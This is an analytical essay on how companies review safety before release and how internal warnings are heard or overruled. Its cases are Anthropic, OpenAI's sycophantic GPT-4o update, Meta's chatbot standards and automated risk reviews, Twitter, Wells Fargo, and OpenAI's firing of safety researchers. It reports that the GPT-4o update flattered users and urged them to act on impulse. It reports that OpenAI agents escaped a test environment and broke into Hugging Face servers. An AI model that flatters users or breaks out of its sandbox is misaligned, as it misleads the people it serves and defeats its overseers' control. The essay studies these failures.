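Frameworks are also poor evidence of how much time reviewers get, but Anthropic's account of its first year under its policy gives some indication. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. Some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities, such as keeping the best of several attempts. Without these techniques, a dangerous model can look weaker than it is. Anthropic judged that these lapses and two others posed minimal risk, and concluded that it needed a better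 way to track its compliance.

Anthropic also lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six so that staff wouldn't have to rush. The change may well have produced better tests, but it shows how a company that writes its own rules can respond to a missed deadline by moving it. No outside regulator had to approve the change. Anthropic still deserves credit for publishing the lapses.

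It is easier to find out whether product engineers know any of these rules. From 2028, the outside auditors that Illinois requires could ask a few dozen randomly chosen engineers and product managers who can delay their next launch, what evidence that person needs, and how they would reach that person that day. The auditors could then ask the person named the same questions.

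## Case reports: AI releases and a bank scandal

Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought a ChatGPT update felt slightly off before the company released it in April 2025. Safety staff at Meta warned about its chatbots, and regional managers at the American bank Wells Fargo complained about sales targets years before the bank's unauthorised accounts became a national scandal. According to the available reports, all these warnings reached people who could have acted on them, and the companies went ahead anyway.

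The quality of the evidence varies widely. OpenAI described its own mistake, while the accounts of Meta depend on leaked documents and a lawsuit. Wells Fargo's independent directors commissioned an investigation that included 100 interviews and a search of more than 35 million documents.

### An update that users liked

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out a new version of GPT-4o, the model most ChatGPT users then used. The new version turned out to be sycophantic. It flattered people and also confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

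OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this got through. Before the release, the company ran automated tests of skills such as mathematics and coding, safety tests, and a trial with a small number of users. Experienced staff also talked to the model, a step OpenAI informally calls a "vibe check". The safety tests could block a release, but they mostly looked for harm that a malicious user might cause.

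None of the release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI's published rules for its models discouraged it, staff had discussed the risk for some time, and researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but nobody had yet turned this work into a test that an update had to pass.

The testers who talked to the model didn't name the problem either. Some were worried about its tone and style, and some said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the good results from the automated tests and the user trial and released the model, a decision it later called "the wrong call". In its account, OpenAI doesn't say who made the decision or whether any tester asked for a delay.

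The user trial was poorly suited to catching this fault because people often like flattering answers. OpenAI thinks the fault came partly from a training signal it had added, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The trial also relied partly on such ratings to evaluate the model, so it was likely to miss the fault.

The testers' unease resembles the doubts that loan officers in Agarwal and Ben-David's study ignored once they were paid by volume. OpenAI's account doesn't mention bonuses, and good numbers may have been persuasive enough without them.

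OpenAI reacted quickly once the model was in use, changing its instructions late on Sunday 27 April and starting to restore the previous version the next day. The rollback took about 24 hours. OpenAI also promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat faults such as deception or a bad personality as reasons to block a release. It said it would block a release based on staff's impressions even when a user trial looked good.

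That promise addresses the decision that went wrong, but OpenAI didn't say whose impressions would count, who could block a release, or how often testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out well. By then OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. Complaints about all five would have been a poor guide, so ignoring the testers was a more serious mistake if they had complained only about this one.

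### When the rule itself is wrong

In August 2025 Reuters reported on an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages, *GenAI: Content Risk Standards*. It defined which chatbot behaviour staff and contractors should accept when building and training the company's AI products. Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold 'sensual' chats with kids, report shows* recounts that the standards allowed chatbots to have romantic or sensual conversations with children. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including the company's chief ethicist, had approved it.

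Meta confirmed that the document was real. It said the passages about children were mistaken and contradicted its policies, and it removed them after Reuters asked about them. A spokesman, Andy Stone, acknowledged that Meta had enforced its ban on such conversations inconsistently. Meta had not revised some other passages that Reuters had questioned.

In this case the written standard for frontline staff was wrong, whereas in most of the earlier examples a sound requirement got lost on its way to the engineers. A tester applying that standard to a chatbot's answer could have passed a conversation that Meta now says it should never have allowed, and training more people to follow the standard would have spread the mistake.

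The approval from three departments may have been less thorough than it sounds. A lawyer might have read the document for legal risk and left child safety to the policy staff, who might have assumed that the ethicist had dealt with it. Reuters' report doesn't show who read which pages or whether anyone objected, so this is only one possible explanation.

There is more evidence of objections to the chatbots themselves. In January 2026, internal Meta messages became public in a lawsuit by New Mexico's attorney general. According to Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026), Mark Zuckerberg approved minors' access to chatbot companions after safety staff warned that the bots could have sexual interactions.

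In January 2024, Meta's head of child safety policy, Ravi Sinha, objected to letting adults create romantic chatbots that portrayed minors, according to messages that The Western Journal relays from The Guardian. Antigone Davis, Meta's global head of safety, also wanted to block these chatbots. One employee wrote that staff had "pushed hard for parental controls" over minors' own use of chatbots. Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots* reports that Zuckerberg didn't want chatbots to have explicit conversations with minors but rejected those controls.

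Stone called the state's account inaccurate and said it relied on selected information, according to IBTimes UK's *Zuckerberg Overruled His Own Safety Experts to Keep 'Romantic' AI Chatbots Online*. A state suing a company will choose the messages that help its case, and other messages might show what else managers considered. Even so, if the messages are genuine, child safety specialists warned of the danger, and the decision was up to someone who could overrule them.

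### Meta's automated risk reviews

Meta was also changing how it reviewed products in general. Allyn and Bond (2025) reported in *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy* that, according to internal documents, the company would soon automate up to 90% of its risk assessments. Until then, risk assessors had to approve an update before it could reach billions of users.

Under the new process, the product team fills in a questionnaire and usually gets an instant decision from an AI system, which lists the risks and the requirements the team has to meet. The team itself then verifies that it has met them before it launches, so much of the process is self-certification. People still review some projects, for instance if the risks are new or the team asks for advice, but not by default.

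Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told Allyn and Bond that most product managers and engineers aren't privacy experts and that "it's not what they are incentivized to prioritize". Meta judges product teams partly by how fast they launch. Krieger had seen earlier self-assessments turn into box-ticking that missed significant risks. He agreed, though, that Meta could automate some of the work.

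Meta responded that it was automating only low-risk decisions, that people would still handle new and complex ones, and that it was auditing the automated decisions. According to the documents, Meta was also considering automation in sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people. Those areas could still include many low-risk projects, such as rewording a help page. How safe this arrangement is depends on who decides that a project is low-risk and what information they use.

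In October 2025 Meta cut jobs in its risk organisation. Michel Protti, its chief compliance and privacy officer for products, said technology could now handle routine work (Shibu, 2025, *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs*). Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams* reports that the cuts affected more than 100 people.

Protti (2026) gave the fullest defence of the system a few months later, in *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review*. He wrote that experts used to spend hours collecting information and filling in forms before a review could start, and that Meta carries out tens of thousands of reviews a year. AI now fills in much of the paperwork, finds the relevant rules and looks for problems while engineers are still writing code.

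This is a better argument than time savings alone. A product manager can adjust the answers on a questionnaire, as the consumer-loan officers adjusted their figures, but would find it harder to mislead a system that reads the code.

Protti writes that in most cases AI does a first pass while experts check its accuracy. The 2025 documents describe an instant decision with no human review by default. Meta may have added checks since then, or the experts may be checking only a sample. Protti calls the results "clear" but gives no figures for problems either system caught or missed.

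Rechecking a sample of decisions can show how well the system works, but it doesn't protect customers from most of its mistakes. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Meta automates 18,000 reviews a year and the AI misses a serious problem in 1% of them, or 180. If experts recheck a random 5% of the decisions, they will find about nine of the 180, assuming they recognise every problem they see. They can tell from those nine that the system needs work, but the other 171 products will still be released. If the experts recheck decisions only after release, all 180 products will reach customers with serious problems.

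None of these accounts links a harmful product to the new process, so they don't yet show that it has failed. A fair comparison would put the same projects through both systems, without telling the human reviewers what the AI had decided, and count what each system missed.

### Twitter's engineers and the privacy order

Twitter is a social network, not an AI product, but its case involves an even simpler form of self-certification. The FTC had fined Twitter $150 million and given it new compliance rules, according to Good Morning America. The company's heads of privacy, information security and compliance reportedly resigned in November 2022, soon after Elon Musk bought it.

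A company lawyer warned colleagues on Slack that engineers would be asked to certify their own compliance with the FTC's rules and other privacy laws, which would put "a huge amount of personal, professional and legal risk onto engineers". The lawyer also claimed to have heard Alex Spiro, Musk's lawyer, say that Musk was willing to take large risks and wasn't afraid of the FTC.

It is unclear how far the plan had gone. Legal Dive presents the lawyer's words as a prediction, based on another lawyer's remark, that the legal department would "have to shift the burden to engineers". The Verge, as quoted in Techdirt's *Does Twitter Have Any Employees Left*, reported that the department was already asking engineers to self-certify, citing the lawyer's note and a second employee. Neither report shows that an engineer signed anything.

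Spiro told staff they wouldn't go to jail if the company broke the FTC's order, according to *Twitter lawyer to employees fearing a FTC crackdown over privacy violations* (Gallagher and Wagner, 2022). That may have been sound legal advice, but in the earlier model it also lowered *L*, the penalty an engineer expects if someone traces a violation to her. Her signature would have raised *q* by making violations easier to trace to her.

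An engineer can't check whether her work follows a rule she doesn't understand, even if she is afraid of breaking it. In the health app experiment, developers mostly failed to comply with privacy law even when told to. If Twitter had carried out the plan, its engineers would have taken over the signing just as senior people who could have explained the order were leaving.

### What Wells Fargo's risk staff knew

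Wells Fargo's retail branch business, called the Community Bank, set sales goals that its own leaders expected only half the regions to meet. The bank ranked branches and regions against each other, and many employees believed they could lose their jobs if they fell short. Some sold customers accounts they didn't need, and some opened accounts without permission.

The *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017), by Wells Fargo's independent directors, found that employees who broke the rules blamed sales pressure more often than bonuses. So dropping the bonuses but keeping the sales goals would probably have left much of the problem in place.

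The branch business had its own risk officer, Claudia Russ Anderson. In principle she was well placed to catch the problem, because she could see from the inside how the business ran. But she reported to its head, Carrie Tolstedt, and had only a secondary reporting line to the central risk department. The directors found that the two women hindered efforts to raise the problem outside the business and withheld from the board the number of employees fired over sales practices.

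Regional managers raised concerns instead. One of them, Lisa Stevens, took hers to the bank's chief risk officer, Michael Loughlin. He could ask questions, try to persuade Tolstedt, and take the matter to a committee of senior managers, the chief executive or the board, but he couldn't order the branch business to change anything.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| September 2012 | Loughlin has the branch business questioned at the senior managers' risk committee and finds its answers unsatisfactory |
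| October 2013 | He learns that the bank has fired employees in Los Angeles over improper sales |
| January 2014 | He includes sales practices in a report to the board on significant risks |
| April 2014 | He learns that the branch business fired about 1,000 people over sales practices in 2013 |
| February 2015 | A report to the board lowers the risk from "High" to "Medium" |
| May 2015 | The Los Angeles City Attorney sues, and Loughlin decides the bank needs an outside review |
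| September 2016 | The bank settles with the city and two federal regulators, and the board learns that it has fired about 5,300 people over sales practices since 2011 |

After Loughlin spoke at a meeting of Stevens's managers in September 2012, Tolstedt told Stevens to stop talking to Loughlin and to "toe the line". Loughlin called the instruction ridiculous when Stevens told him about it. But he had advised two managers who complained about sales pressure to raise it with Stevens and then, if necessary, with Tolstedt, who was responsible for the sales goals.

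Loughlin's lack of authority explains only part of the delay. Nothing in the account suggests he had to wait until 2014 to warn the board, and in his own review of 2013 he wrote, "I should have pushed harder." By the end of 2014 he thought the branch business had made good progress. He told the chair of the board's risk committee that there was a "good story" and that the committee probably didn't need to hear it, but the chair asked to hear it.

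The central staff also did not share what they knew. Another senior risk executive had known that the branch business fired about 1,000 people a year over sales practices, but thought this was a low and stable number for such a large business. She left the bank around the end of 2013. A few months later, Loughlin was surprised by the same figure. Two experienced people had drawn opposite conclusions from a count of the violations the bank caught.

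The share of new accounts that customers put money into would have been a more useful figure. The branch business itself tracked this rate, which fell from about 90% of new current and savings accounts in 2005 to below 80% in 2012. People leave accounts empty for many reasons, but a long decline suggests that staff were opening accounts nobody wanted. The rate was above 95% by 2016, after the bank had slowed the growth of its sales goals and begun to watch sales more closely.

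Internal audit didn't make up for the weakness of the central risk staff. It rated the branch business's risk culture "strong" in 2013 and 2014, and still "satisfactory" in March 2016, according to Shared Assessments, which cites the directors' report. The auditors checked whether controls existed and worked, but didn't think it was their job to ask why so many employees were breaking the rules.

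After the settlement, the bank abolished product sales goals in its branches and fired five senior executives of the branch business for cause. It took back or cancelled more than $180 million in pay. It also moved 4,100 risk employees from the business units to the central risk department in 2016 and planned to move another 1,100 the next year.

The directors concluded that a strong central risk department manages risk best. Their evidence shows what went wrong when risk staff answered to the business they were meant to challenge. But centralisation alone may not have prevented the scandal, because Loughlin, who already worked at the centre, also came to believe that the problem was under control. He needed both information from outside Tolstedt's staff and the power to act on it.

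The report has limits as a source because the directors oversaw an investigation of a company they had been supervising, and Tolstedt declined, on her lawyers' advice, to be interviewed. The directors listed three things they should have done better, including moving to central risk management sooner, but Bloxham (2017), in *Here's How Wells Fargo's Board Of Directors Just Failed Customers*, argued that the report failed to get at the root causes. An internal investigation had found a rise in sales misconduct as early as 2004, according to a Republican staff report for the House Financial Services Committee.

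### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Tolstedt wanted to control who spoke to the central risk staff. In October 2026, a dispute at OpenAI raised a similar question about how safety staff may speak to people outside the company. The press first reported on 1 October that OpenAI had dismissed three safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni.

In July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate. Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI, and Balesni also worked on the investigation.

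OpenAI said that an inquiry had found the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It told Forlini (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026) that it had found a pattern of misconduct. OpenAI did not disclose the specific violations, and it did not link the firings to the Hugging Face incident or to communication with METR.

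The three gave their account in an open letter of 8 October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. Each case was different:

- Korbak said OpenAI told him, but not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. He replied publicly that talking to METR was his job. The letter maintains that he made every effort to follow the policies as they then stood.
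- Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning open to monitoring. By the letter's account, he kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing documents.
- Wang still had access to an executive's email, which she had needed for recruiting. According to the letter, she had asked the IT department to remove it, accidentally opened a sensitive message, and told the executive within minutes.

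The letter also denies that they leaked information to the press about a less monitorable design for OpenAI's models.

The accounts conflict most directly over the rules. OpenAI calls its policies clear, but the letter says the company was still developing its policies for the Hugging Face investigation "in real time". Both could be partly true, since OpenAI might have had a clear general rule on confidential information but no settled rule on what to tell an outside investigator. Dated copies of the policies and a list of the alleged violations would help settle this, though OpenAI may have legal or privacy reasons for not publishing the list.

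The researchers worry that the dismissals have made their former colleagues afraid to disagree openly about safety. They have an interest in saying so, and neither the letter nor the press reports include a survey of the remaining staff. Still, the dismissals could have that effect even if OpenAI's account is accurate, because employees who don't know what the three did wrong can't tell which conversations are allowed and may avoid legitimate ones too.

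California's SB 53 offers such an employee little help, because its special protections don't cover reports to outside evaluators. The letter asks OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations, which OpenAI could do without discussing anyone's dismissal.

The researchers also worried that OpenAI would use the firings to end its work with METR, but METR was among the evaluators OpenAI took on in November.

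### Why successful reviews stay out of sight

All of these cases came to light because something had gone wrong or somebody had objected. Successful reviews are less likely to become public. If a reviewer persuades a team to fix a chatbot before release, no victims sue and no product is withdrawn, and the company may prefer not to disclose that it nearly released something dangerous.

Another invented example shows how little published failures reveal. Suppose two companies each release 20 harmful products, and journalists discover one in five of them.

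| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful products before review | 420 | 21 |
| Stopped by review | 400 | 1 |
| Released | 20 | 20 |
| Reported in the press | 4 | 4 |

Company A's reviewers catch 95% of the harmful products and Company B's catch 5%, but the public reads four news stories about each company. Anyone who wanted to copy the better review process couldn't tell from the news which company had it.

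Good reviewers can make a company look worse. OpenAI's update is embarrassing partly because some testers had doubts and the company overruled them. Without those testers, OpenAI would have released the same model but had no ignored warning to disclose.

Safety checks have delayed some AI releases. In July 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced on X that the company was postponing an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, to do more safety tests. OpenAI released it in early August. The company could withdraw the GPT-4o update within a day, but it could not take back a model that people had downloaded, so it had good reason to be careful. Altman didn't say in the announcement whether a reviewer had asked for the delay, so it is weak evidence about who had the power to stop the release.

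Researchers inside a company could study releases as they happen instead of waiting for failures to make the news. Before each release, testers could write down whether they would launch the product and how sure they were, and somebody outside the team could later record what went wrong. Most of these notes would be about products that turned out fine, which the public cases lack. After fifty releases, the company would have some idea of how seriously to take a tester who says a model feels slightly off.
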